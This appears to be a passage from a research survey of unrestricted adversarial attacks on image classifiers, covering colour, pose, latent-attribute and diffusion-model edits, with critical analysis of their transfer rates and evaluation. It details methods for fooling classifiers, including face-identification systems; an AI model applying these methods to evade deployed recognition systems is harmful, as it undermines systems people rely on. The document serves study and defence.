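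The cAdv attack starts from a colourisation network, which adds plausible colours to a greyscale picture and accepts small patches of colour as hints. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, keep this network fixed and use the classifier's gradient to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label. The network also estimates how uncertain each area's colour is. The attack takes its 50 initial hints from areas with predictable colours, such as grey roads, so the larger changes tend to fall on objects whose colours are harder to predict, such as umbrellas.

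ReColorAdv, the attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one function to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. It defines the function on a grid of colours, interpolates between the grid points and adjusts the function using the classifier's gradient. It also limits how far any colour may move and penalises functions that treat similar colours differently. With access to the gradient, the attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%.

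*Natural Color Fool* uses a library of real colours: 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface, taken from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. The program draws a distribution for each region, blends the draws in proportion to area, and then recolours the whole picture with a single formula:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here x is a pixel's colour in Lab, μ is the average colour of the photograph, μ_H is the average of the blended target, and T is a 3 × 3 matrix that stretches and rotates the range of colours. The regions determine the blended target, but the formula applies one transformation to the whole photograph, and it can change lightness as well as colour. The program generates 50 random recolourings, keeps the one that most misleads the surrogate, and improves T over 15 gradient steps. It does this ten times and submits only the best result to the target classifier,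 after testing 500 random recolourings on the surrogate.

### Do colour changes transfer better than bounded noise?

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues claim that unrestricted changes generally transfer better than bounded ones, and that ColorFool transfers better than earlier attacks. They tested ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the much older, less accurate AlexNet on 3,000 photographs of places, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 3,000 ImageNet images. They report a fooling rate, which isn't inflated by errors a network already made on clean images. ColorFool's fooling rate was at least 91.7% on the network it was tuned on and ranged from 5.5% to 69.6% on the others.

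The three datasets each give six pairs of surrogate and unseen target, or 18 in all. ColorFool beat the best of four bounded attacks in 10 of them. It won all six comparisons in which AlexNet was the target, but only 4 of the 12 in which the target was a ResNet. The simpler hue-and-saturation shift beat the best bounded attack in 15 of the 18. The results therefore support the general claim better than the claim about ColorFool. The researchers partly concede this, noting that the older hue-and-saturation attack transfers better.

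They attribute the older attack's advantage to its large colour changes across the whole image, including regions that matter more to the classifier. Their own results cast doubt on the role of regions, because a version of ColorFool without the special treatment of people, plants, water and sky transferred almost equally well, with no difference above 3.7 percentage points in any pair. The size of the changes is a likelier explanation. ColorFool starts with faint changes and stops at the first success, so its images may only just cross the surrogate's boundary, while the older attack's hue shift can turn red into green on its first try.

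The bounded attacks in this comparison were also weak. Two of them, DeepFool and SparseFool, search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and a third stops once the surrogate's label changes. Only one was designed to transfer. Bhattad and colleagues used a similar set of attacks for comparison. Their colour attack, made on ResNet-50, succeeded on 28.6% of images against DenseNet-121 and 31.0% against VGG19, while two bounded attacks reached at most 17.3% and 13.0% on those networks. Stronger bounded attacks transfer far better. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one made on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 87.8% on VGG-16. No colour attack in these experiments comes close to that rate on an unseen network, although the images and networks differ. The evidence shows that colour changes transfer better than noise tuned narrowly to one surrogate, but it does not show that they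 transfer better than bounded attacks in general.

*Natural Color Fool* compares colour attacks only with each other. The table gives the error on all 1,000 images of the ImageNet-compatible dataset, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The last two targets are vision transformers.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
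| Hue-and-saturation shift | 46.9% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9% | 38.1% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

Clean error makes up a large part of the weaker results. ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S is only 3.4 points above the network's error rate on unmodified images. If every image misclassified before the attack stays misclassified, Natural Color Fool succeeds on 64.0% of the images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and ColorFool on 16.6%. Scores for colour attacks from 2026 appear with the diffusion-model experiments below.

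The results on the two transformers give mixed support to the low-frequency explanation. The hue shift caused almost as many errors on ViT-S as on VGG-19, whereas the pixel noise in Wang and colleagues' benchmark lost most of its effect between a convolutional network and a transformer. But the hue shift caused only half as many errors on DeiT-S, so a broad change does not transfer equally well to every transformer. Bhattad and colleagues' second attack, which borrows fine texture from another photograph, reached 24.5% on DenseNet-121, compared with 28.6% for their colour attack. Broad changes therefore had only a small advantage over fine ones between these convolutional networks. The texture attack's 34.8% on VGG19 is not pure transfer, because the attack uses VGG19's own features to copy the texture.

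### How much the surrogate contributes

An ablation in *Natural Color Fool* separates the effect of the colour edit from the effect of searching for a good edit. The surrogate was Inception-v3, a convolutional network. The last column gives the average error of eight networks that the attack never used.

| Recolouring | Error on the surrogate | Average error on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 11.1% |
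| One at random | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Best of 50 on the surrogate | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| Full method | 83.8% | 46.8% |

A single random recolouring, chosen without any classifier, accounts for more than two-fifths of the full method's effect on unseen networks. That fits the theory that unusual colours cause errors in many networks without optimisation. The rest of the effect comes from using the surrogate to select recolourings, and this selection transfers inefficiently. Between the random recolouring and the full method, the error rose by 56.5 points on the surrogate and by 20.4 on the unseen networks, a little over a third as much. In this experiment, transfer kept rising as optimisation continued, whereas the overfitting explanation predicted that it would stall or fall.

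The first two results on the surrogate also show that repeated tries on an image are not independent. At 27.3% per try, 50 independent tries would fool the surrogate on practically every image, but the actual 50 tries fooled it on 51.6%.

Images transferred better when they were made on several surrogates. Those made on ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 together raised ResNet-50's error to 71.6%, compared with 64.3% to 66.7% for images made on only one of the three.

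### Poses of rendered objects

It is hard to change only an object's pose in a photograph, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the renderings correctly when the objects were in common poses, so the artificial images were not the main difficulty. When the researchers chose rotations and positions at random, the network labelled only 3.09% of poses correctly for the median object. Changing the lighting made little difference.

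For each object, the transfer test used 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. For the median object, AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. These are among the highest transfer rates in the literature, but they are almost no evidence of a surrogate's value, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects in a separate test. Choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 therefore raised AlexNet's error rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and an attacker would have done almost as well by choosing poses at random.

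AlexNet repeated Inception-v3's wrong label in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. With 1,000 possible labels, this is far more agreement than chance would produce, which suggests that the networks share some cues. Still, the networks usually gave different wrong labels, as one would expect if each extrapolated from a training set with few such views.

Some of the random poses place the object very far from the camera or very close to it, and the sampling rule does not ensure that a person could still name it. This is less of a problem in a second experiment, in which Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8° and 10°, depending on the axis, and rotations that small should rarely make a bus unrecognisable. However, the experiment tested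 only Inception-v3, so it does not show whether the same rotations would fool another network.

### What changing one property can establish

When the renderer keeps an object's shape, texture, lighting and background fixed, a new label must be due to the pose. The cause is less certain with photographs, because rotating one leaves black corners and can cut off part of the object. Engstrom and colleagues prevented the cropping by adding a border wide enough to preserve the whole picture, and trained networks on the bordered images. The search through all the combinations still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%, so lost content was not the main cause.

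The hue-and-saturation shift keeps "value" fixed, but it can still change a picture's pattern of light and dark as well as its colours. Pure yellow and pure blue, for example, have the same value, but their apparent brightness is about 226 and 29 on a scale of 255, by the usual conversion to greyscale. One of the defences in *Natural Color Fool* incidentally tests how much this matters, because it converts each image to greyscale before VGG-19 classifies it. If an attack works through colour alone, the conversion should remove its effect. The figures below are the rise in error over clean images, in percentage points, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

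| Attack | In colour | After conversion to greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| ColorFool | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| cAdv | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 | 11.2 |

For four of the attacks, most of the effect disappears with the colour. The remainder is smallest for cAdv, which reuses the original lightness. ReColorAdv keeps nearly all of its effect, probably because its function can alter lightness as well, so its success is weak evidence about colour. (Converting to greyscale is a costly defence in any case: it raises VGG-19's error on clean images from 11.4% to 26.7%.)

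Showing that colour or pose causes an error does not explain why it does. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on both original and colour-shifted images, and its accuracy under their attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%. Both the shared-features explanation and the explanation based on gaps in the training data predict this, the first because colour no longer indicates the class and the second because the training data now includes blue frogs. Bhattad and colleagues found signs of both. When they removed the constraints that keep colours realistic, an image pushed towards the label "golf cart" turned green, like a golf course, and a road pushed towards "tench", a fish, turned blue. These colours reflect associations the network learned in training. Their more realistic images contained patches where colour changed but brightness did not, a pattern they think ImageNet networks have rarely or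 never been trained on.

Retraining on new poses has similarly mixed results. After Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on misclassified poses of their 30 objects, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular objects in new poses, but had learned little about how buses in general look from below. Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the full search from 2.8% to 58.9%, but ImageNet accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Missing training examples are evidently part of the cause, but adding them does not always solve the problem.

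None of these designs can show on its own that an altered image is still a valid example of its class, or that people would accept its colours as natural. That requires the human studies described below. The designs also provide little evidence about combined changes. An attacker may turn an object, relight it and recolour the wall at once, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

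## Experiments that edit attributes such as expression, beard or stroke width

Adding a smile or thickening a pen stroke takes more than the simple arithmetic that shifts a photograph's hue, so attackers use a generative model that has learned such changes from many pictures. The early experiments, from 2019 to 2023, mostly used handwritten digits and faces. In nearly all of them, the attacker queried the target classifier while making the image, or even knew its gradient, so few of the success rates measure transfer.

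### Editing a picture through its latent code

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder E compresses an image x into a latent code z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the code back into an image that resembles x. Changing a number in the code before decoding it edits the image. In an ordinary autoencoder, a single number tends to affect several properties, such as a digit's slant, width and thickness. A code is "disentangled" if each number controls one property and hardly affects the rest.

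The 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues needs codes that are disentangled and also independent of the class. Stroke width qualifies, because any digit can be thick or thin. To obtain such codes, they train the encoder to keep the sum of four penalties low:

reconstruction error + distance from a normal distribution + γ · TC(z) + class information in z

The first penalty rises when the decoded image departs from the original. The second keeps the codes close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The third, weighted by γ, is the total correlation:

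TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_M))

Here q(z) is the joint distribution of the M numbers in the code, and KL measures how far it is from the distribution the numbers would have if they were independent. For the fourth penalty, a separate classifier predicts the image's label from z, and the encoder learns to produce codes from which the classifier can do no better than a uniform guess. Disentangled codes tend to decode to blurry pictures, so a "boosted" version of the method measures reconstruction quality using the features of a network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

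The first and fourth penalties conflict. In these formulas the decoder receives only z, so z must keep some information about the class for the decoder to draw a 7 rather than a 1. A large enough change to one number in z may therefore change the digit itself.

For digits, the code has 20 numbers, and Wang and colleagues select 11 that control visible properties, such as thickness, rotation and horizontal width. Faces vary in too many ways for so short a code, so they train two autoencoders that share a larger code, one on ordinary faces and one on faces with the desired attribute, such as a smile. The shared code consists of 256 grids of 64 × 64 numbers, and the attack adds the same amount to every number in one grid. They select four grids, which control lighting, smile, beard and age.

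### The search for a harmful edit

Suppose the target F gives the image x the label y. The attack looks for the smallest change Δz to the code's i-th number that satisfies three conditions:

x* = D(z₁, …, zᵢ + Δz, …, z_M)

F(x*) ≠ y,  ‖Δz‖ ≤ ε,  similarity(x*, x) ≥ θ

The usual measure of similarity is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local patterns of light and dark. Identical images score 100 on the scale used here.

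The program needs no gradient. It draws N random values of Δz from a narrow range near zero, decodes each one and asks the target for a label. If too few of the labels change, or if the pictures differ too much from the original, it moves on to a range further out. The share of draws that work is the effective ratio:

effective ratio = (number of draws with F(x*) ≠ F(x)) / N

This ratio measures how reliably an attribute causes errors. By default, an image counts as a success only if the ratio reaches 10%. Most attacks have no such threshold, since an attacker who needs one misclassified image can stop at the first.

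### Success rates on digits and faces

Wang and colleagues attacked two classifiers: LeNet, a small convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, and a ResNet-50 that identifies people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 81.3% accuracy. They varied codes that control attributes of the image. When an attack counted as successful if at least a tenth of the sampled settings fooled the classifier, editing one chosen code succeeded on more than 80% of images, and allowing any of the codes raised the rate to 100%. Both rates fell towards zero when the threshold was half of the settings. Most images therefore had some setting of an attribute such as stroke width that caused a misclassification, but almost none had an attribute for which most settings did.

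The 100% success rate comes partly from having several attributes to choose from. If three codes each worked on 80% of images, independently of the others, at least one would work on 99.2%. Repeated tries raise the success rate of colour attacks in the same way.

For comparison, random changes to the whole code at once had a success rate of 0% under the 10% rule, meaning that fewer than a tenth of the draws fooled the target. Some draws may still have fooled it. Wang and colleagues note that attacks of this kind aim for the smallest change that causes an error, and that one such change is enough.

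Wang and colleagues do not state whether these rates come from the digits or the faces. LeNet, the digit classifier, is a weak target, a two-layer design from the 1990s that sorts small grey images into ten classes, so its failures are a poor guide to how larger networks behave on photographs. The face classifier is far larger, but it mislabels 18.7% of unmodified images. The reported rate is a fooling rate, which counts any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. If 80% was the rate for faces and the edits changed the label of every face the classifier already had wrong, the success rate on correctly labelled faces would be (80 − 18.7) / 81.3, or about 75%.

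The program also compares the edited picture with the original photograph rather than with the decoded but unedited picture D(E(x)), so a label change caused only by the imperfect decoder would count as a success for the edit. This was probably rare. If the target mislabelled a picture as soon as it was decoded, the picture would stay mislabelled under most small edits, and its effective ratio would be well above 50%. Wang and colleagues found almost no successes with ratios that high.

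Every draw is a query to the target classifier, and the experiments did not test the finished images on a second classifier, so none of these figures is a transfer rate. Wang and colleagues leave edits that fool several classifiers to future work. They again emphasise attacks on black-box classifiers in the abstract of the journal version, *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation in Latent Space* (2023), but in the 2020 experiments "black-box" meant that the attacker could query the target freely without seeing its parameters.

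### One edit for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on many images. An attacker could use queries to develop it on a few images and then apply it to new ones without further testing. Wang and colleagues looked for such edits only on LeNet. For each of five digits, they found changes to one code that flipped the label on 100 images, averaged those changes, and applied the average to 100 other images of the same digit. They repeated this for four codes.

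In one test, a change derived from a single arbitrary image fooled the classifier on about 30% of new images. Elsewhere the paper gives the usual rate as 10–20%, and it also reports that more than 70% of single-image changes could fool the classifier on 20% of new images. Averaging over more images raised the rate until it levelled off. When the whole code was changed at random instead, most single-image changes fooled the classifier on fewer than 10% of new images.

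Because LeNet's clean error is only 0.9%, the edits must have caused nearly all of these errors. The test sets are small, though, and with 100 images a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. A rate of 10–30% is also far below the 80% that the search achieved when it could adapt the edit to each image. A stroke change that makes the network misclassify one 7 often has no such effect on another. This test did not address whether the same change would also cause errors in a different network.

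### Whether the edited picture keeps its class

Decoded digits stayed close to the originals, with an average SSIM of 81.9 for the basic method and 84.3 for the boosted one. Faces averaged only 30.9 and 32.3. Wang and colleagues give a default threshold of 52 for a successful image, so both face averages would have been at least 52 if every counted face had met it.

The paper attributes the lower scores for faces than for digits to the more complex features of faces, which would take more labelled data and deeper networks to disentangle. It does not explain how an average of 31 or 32 fits with a threshold of 52. The threshold may have been lower for faces, or the averages may include pictures that would not have counted as successes. In either case, the edits altered much more than a smile. A low SSIM does not prove that people would see a different person, because shifting a face slightly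 also lowers the score. But a classifier that identifies people may have been reacting to a poor reconstruction, and the measurements cannot separate that from the effect of the expression.

The digits have a different problem, which is that the classifier may be right about the edited image. In one example, Wang and colleagues change the thickness of a 7 until the classifier returns 1, but people may read the result as a 1 too. At one point they describe the goal as fooling "both a classifier and human". A changed digit is a real possibility because they varied codes from −10 to 10, while training pushes the codes towards a normal distribution in which nearly all values lie between −3 and 3. The decoder therefore had almost no training in drawing digits from codes outside that range.

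In the same year, Wang's group published a defence that relies on nearly the opposite observation. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang et al., 2020) starts from the idea that a classifier's label for a normal digit generally stays the same when the stroke thickness varies, whereas its label for an image with adversarial noise is sensitive to such changes. The attack's and the defence's observations can both be true if moderate changes in thickness leave a normal digit's label intact and larger ones do not. The attack's success would then depend heavily on how much distortion one accepts before calling the result a different digit.

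### Attacks that follow the gradient through an editing model

A year earlier, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had edited faces with full access to the target. Their main tool was the Fader Network, an autoencoder whose decoder takes a number for each attribute, such as eyeglasses or age. The attack computes the target's gradient with respect to these numbers by backpropagating through the decoder, and adjusts them until the label changes. The target was a gender classifier trained on CelebA, with an accuracy of 99.7%. The table gives its accuracy on 500 test faces after this attack and after the worst of ten random attribute settings.

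| Attributes edited | Editing model | Following the gradient | Worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader Network | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | Fader Network | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | Fader Network | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader Network | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Five attributes | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

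The Fader Network results contradict the prediction, supported by Engstrom and colleagues' rotations, that gradients help little when an edit has only one to three adjustable attributes. The eyeglasses edit has only one slider, yet ten random draws fooled the classifier on 11% of faces and the gradient attack on 48%. If harmful settings had made up 10% of the slider's range for an image, ten draws would have found one 65% of the time. Harmful settings must therefore have occupied less than 3% of the range on average, or have lain outside the range that the random draws covered. The second explanation is plausible because Joshi and colleagues' published algorithm has no step that limits the slider values. With AttGAN, a different editing model, random edits did about as well as the gradient attack or much better.

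The right-hand column is more relevant to a black-box attacker, though even those results assume ten queries to the target. In all but one of the Fader Network tests, ten random edits left the accuracy at 81% or higher. Random changes of age or nose shape evidently harm this classifier much less than random recolourings harm ImageNet networks, although it is also harder to change a classifier's answer when it has only two labels to choose from instead of 1,000.

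More attributes made the attack stronger. The best single attribute left an accuracy of 14%, while sets of three left 1–3%. Joshi and colleagues support this with a bound for a simplified case, in which a linear classifier separates two round clouds of data points and the attacker can shift a point along k fixed directions. In compact form,

error ≤ exp(−(m − kcε)² / 2σ²), provided that m ≥ kcε

Here m is the distance from the centre of each cloud to the classifier's boundary, σ is the spread of the clouds, ε limits the change to each pixel, and c measures how strongly the k directions affect the pixels and the classifier's output. As k grows, the bracket shrinks and the bound allows more errors. The bound is only an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do, so it does not prove that extra attributes cause damage. It also assumes that images shift along fixed directions, which is not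 how Fader Networks edit them.

Some of the edits may also have changed the correct label. The attributes edited in the AttGAN tests include moustaches and, in one test, eyebrows, both of which people use to judge whether a face is male or female. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate fully, so changing one can alter others. They also found many faces with severe visible artefacts that the classifier still labelled correctly, which suggests that obvious changes often do not fool it.

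Qiu and colleagues (2020) also edit attributes through a generative model in *SemanticAdv*, which is distinct from SemAdv, the hue-and-saturation shift. Their attacks are targeted, which is a harder task than the one Wang and colleagues or Joshi and colleagues attempted. Qiu and colleagues report high success rates on faces and street scenes, both with and without access to the target's parameters. A later section covers their tests on commercial face services.

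### Images made against one face classifier and tested on three others

A diffusion model also has a latent code, the noisy version of the image from which it starts. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) used this code to attack a ResNet-18 that identifies 307 people in CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits, with 89.05% accuracy. They also ran tests on AFHQ, which contains cat, dog and wild-animal faces, but their analysis concentrates on the human faces.

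Their first method adds noise to a portrait, then adjusts the noisy code, the diffusion model's own parameters, or both. The adjustment minimises

λ · LPIPS(x, x*) − KL(f(x), f(x*))

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using the features of a trained network, and KL here measures how far a classifier f's output has moved. The method tries to change f's output while keeping the portrait similar. In the white-box version, f is the target, while in the version labelled black-box it is an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet's objects and animals. Both versions check the target's predicted label after every 15 adjustment steps and continue until it changes, so even the black-box version queries the target.

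The second method replaces part of one portrait's code with the corresponding part of another person's. It chooses the region to replace by using a map of the features that matter most to the target. Computing this map requires the target's gradients.

The table compares the methods on 500 portraits. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of images is from a reference set in the features of a trained network, and higher scores mean less natural images. Two sets of unmodified portraits scored 30.7.

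| Attack | Labels changed on ResNet-18 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model adjusted with the target's gradient | 99.4% | 36.7 |
| Code and model adjusted with Inception-v3 | 100% | 94.4 |
| Only the code adjusted with Inception-v3 | 59.2% | 115.0 |
| Features transplanted from another face | 98.8–99.8% | 64.4–67.1 |
| Joshi and colleagues' attack, editing age | 71.8% | 48.9 |
| LatentHSJA, with 1,000 queries | 100% | 83.5 |

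LatentHSJA, a 2022 query attack by Na, Ji and Kim, uses only the target classifier's top label. It starts with an image of a different class, which the target already labels differently from the original image, and moves its latent code towards the original's for as long as the label stays wrong. The attack therefore succeeds from the start, and extra queries make the image more like the original.

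Wang, Duan and colleagues then showed the images to three classifiers that had not been used to make them: ResNet-101, MNASNet and DenseNet-121. They plot the transfer rates in the main text but do not list them there. The images adjusted with Inception-v3 transferred best. They write that they expected this because that version does not depend on exact information about ResNet-18. They also observe that the white-box version concentrates its changes in a small area of the face, whereas the black-box version alters details more widely, a difference that fits the overfitting explanation.

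The images that transferred best may have done so simply because they were also the most distorted, and the experiment cannot rule this out. Their FID was between 94 and 115, and Wang, Duan and colleagues describe them as unrealistic and dissimilar to the originals. Larger changes also fooled more unseen networks in the colour experiments. In addition, a badly deformed portrait may no longer show a recognisable person, and it is then unclear whether a classifier that names someone else has made a mistake. Separating the two explanations would require comparing white-box and black-box images with equal distortion.

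### What queries add to transfer

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack is in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested both on the ImageNet-compatible dataset with the same eleven target networks. Earlier attacks had already combined queries with generative models. AdvFlow, for example, estimated gradients in a generative model's latent space but then forced the image back within a pixel bound. Chen and colleagues set no such bound on the final image.

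Their program adds noise to the photograph and then removes it in five steps with Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model. Before the first step and after each of the five, it questions the target and adjusts the code. Let S(z) be the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the most likely wrong class when it sees the decoded code z. The best of the six query methods they tried estimates the hidden gradient as

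ĝ = (1/q) Σₖ [S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z)] / η · uₖ

where u₁ to u_q are random directions and η is a small step. If a step in direction uₖ makes the wrong class more likely, the estimate leans that way. The program then moves every number in the code up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of ĝ. With 60 or 120 queries at each of the six points, an image costs at most 360 or 720 queries.

For transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues averaged each target's accuracy over all the other networks used as surrogates. The strongest attack was APA-GC, which also uses a diffusion model. The success rates below are minimums, because they are calculated from the average accuracies assuming that no attack corrects an image the target had already misclassified.

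| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy left | Success rate on correct images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | – | 57.8 |
| APA-GC (transfer) | 0 | 17.7% | 80.2% | 72.0 |
| Query attack | up to 360 | 21.3% | 76.2% | 59.4 |
| Query attack | up to 720 | 12.1% | 86.5% | 59.6 |
| Query attack steered towards the runner-up class | up to 725 | 6.1% | 93.2% | 67.4 |

With a single untested image, the best transfer attack thus achieved a success rate between those of the query-based attack at 360 and 720 queries. The query-based attack produced better images. Its FID was barely higher than that of the unmodified photographs, while the transfer attack had the worst FID of all the unrestricted attacks compared.

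The gain from queries varies considerably between targets. Chen and colleagues list results for a closely related query method that reduced average accuracy to 12.6% with up to 720 queries. It reduced accuracy on Mixer-L to 5.7%, compared with 19.5% for APA-GC. The difference was much smaller on ConvNeXt (23.1% against 24.0%), and on Swin-B, a vision transformer, the query method did slightly worse than APA-GC (21.6% against 21.2%). Queries helped most where the target had weaknesses that images made on other networks did not fully exploit.

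How an attacker uses queries matters as much as how many there are. A method that changes one number of the code at a time left an average accuracy of 70.8% with the same budget of 720 queries. Chen and colleagues also adapted LatentHSJA, which sees only labels, to their diffusion model and ran it against ResNet-50. It left an accuracy of 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, whereas their own attack, which uses the classifier's scores, left 20.8% after 360 and 10.3% after 720. The label-only attack got worse with more queries because its images moved closer to the original and ended up right on the class boundary, where rounding the pixel values to save the file often restored the correct label. Suya and colleagues had found label-only attacks competitive, but with 100,000 queries per attack. Access to scores appears to help a great deal when the attacker has only a few hundred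 queries.

Chen and colleagues report that their attack mainly alters fine textures, such as those of a licence plate or rough ground. These edits are harder to name than a smile or a thicker stroke. The strongest version of the attack also steers the diffusion model towards the class that the target classifier ranks second, and they acknowledge that this can add features of that class to the image. If a photograph of a wolf gains some husky features, the classifier's new prediction may be partly right. FID cannot detect this because it measures how natural a set of images looks, not whether each image still matches its label.

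## Diffusion-model attacks tested across architectures

An attacker can also edit a photograph with a diffusion model without querying the target, by following the gradient of a surrogate classifier. Such attacks have appeared since 2023. They transfer much better than most of the colour attacks described earlier, although their changes are often harder to describe.

### From photograph to attacked image

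The attacks differ in detail but share one procedure:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph x into a latent code, z₀ = E(x).
2. The program adds noise to the code over τ steps, which gives z_τ. Some attacks stop part of the way, while others continue to almost pure noise.
3. It adds a change δ to the noisy code.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, turning z_τ + δ into a clean code.
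5. A decoder turns this code into an image, and the surrogate classifies it. The program then adjusts δ to increase the surrogate's error and returns to step 4.

In ordinary noising, the code after t steps is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the code is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. Random noise would make the model return a somewhat different picture each time, so most of these attacks use a deterministic method called DDIM inversion. It takes the formula for removing noise,

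z_{t−1} = a_t z_t + b_t ε_θ(z_t, t, C)

and runs it backwards. Here a_t and b_t are fixed numbers for each step, ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise, and C is a caption, often just the name of the true class. Going backwards, the program needs the noise estimate at z_t before it knows z_t, so it substitutes the estimate at z_{t−1}. As *SCA* (2024), which presents another attack of this family, points out, the inversion is therefore only approximate, and it is hard to find the exact code that corresponds to the clean image.

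For step 5, Pan and colleagues use the same update as a common bounded pixel attack, but apply it to the code:

m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁,  δ ← δ + η · sign(m)

The gradient g shows how the attack's objective changes with δ, and the momentum m smooths the gradient across updates. With 20 updates and a step size η of 0.01, no number in δ can exceed 0.2. An "unrestricted" attack can thus tightly limit how much the latent code changes. This does not tightly limit how much the pixels change, because small changes to the code can alter a picture considerably.

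Adding more noise lets the attack change the image more freely but preserves less of the original. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Jianqi Chen, Hao Chen and colleagues (2023) divide the diffusion process into 20 steps and add noise for only five. With ten steps and without their other safeguards, the FID rose to 97.9, compared with 66.7 for five steps and 57.8 for the unmodified photographs. They also argue that denoising helps the attack transfer because it removes fine noise and leaves broader changes.

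The main practical difficulty is memory, because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step and a straightforward implementation must store each step's intermediate results.

### What each attack changes

Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, objected that earlier attacks chose by hand which content to alter, such as colour or texture. Their attack, ACA (Adversarial Content Attack), instead maps the photograph onto a low-dimensional surface that represents natural images and moves it along that surface in a direction that misleads the surrogate. It inverts the photograph all the way to noise and saves memory with a shortcut called the skip gradient, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*:

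gradient at the noisy code ≈ ρ × gradient at the denoised code

The shortcut treats the whole denoising process as multiplication by a constant, ρ. On normally trained networks, Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues report average gains of 13.3 to 50.4% over earlier attacks.

DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, uses the diffusion model as a second surrogate. The model's cross-attention maps record how strongly each word of the caption relates to each part of the picture. DiffAttack spreads this attention evenly over the image, so that the model no longer connects the word "dog" with the dog. A separate penalty preserves the self-attention maps, which capture the picture's layout. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, including the caption lowered the average accuracy of unseen networks from 70.0% to 66.5%, but spreading the attention lowered it only slightly further, to 65.4%.

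Pan and colleagues briefly describe two attacks from 2025. VENOM, by Kuurila-Zhang, Haoyu Chen and Zhao, adds text-guided generation, and DiffAdvMAP, by Zhengzhao Pan, Hua Chen and Xiaogang Zhang, adds a mapping in latent space.

APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment), the attack by Jiang and colleagues, works on keeping the picture similar and fooling the surrogate in separate stages, whereas other attacks pursue both goals together. It first fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on the photograph, so that the diffusion model still reproduces the photograph when the code changes slightly. It then attacks by adjusting both the noisy code and the noise estimate at each of the last ten denoising steps, shifting the estimate in the direction that misleads the surrogate. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, it averages the gradient over blends of intermediate and final images, randomly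 padded, resized and brightened. One version, APA-SG, uses ACA's skip gradient. The other, APA-GC, computes the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, and it reduces the process from 50 steps to ten to save time.

IDATA, the 2026 attack by Pan and colleagues, solves the memory problem by making every step exactly reversible. It keeps two copies of the code, z^x and z^y, and updates each with a noise estimate taken from the other:

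u^x = a z^x + b ε_θ(z^y),  u^y = a z^y + b ε_θ(u^x)

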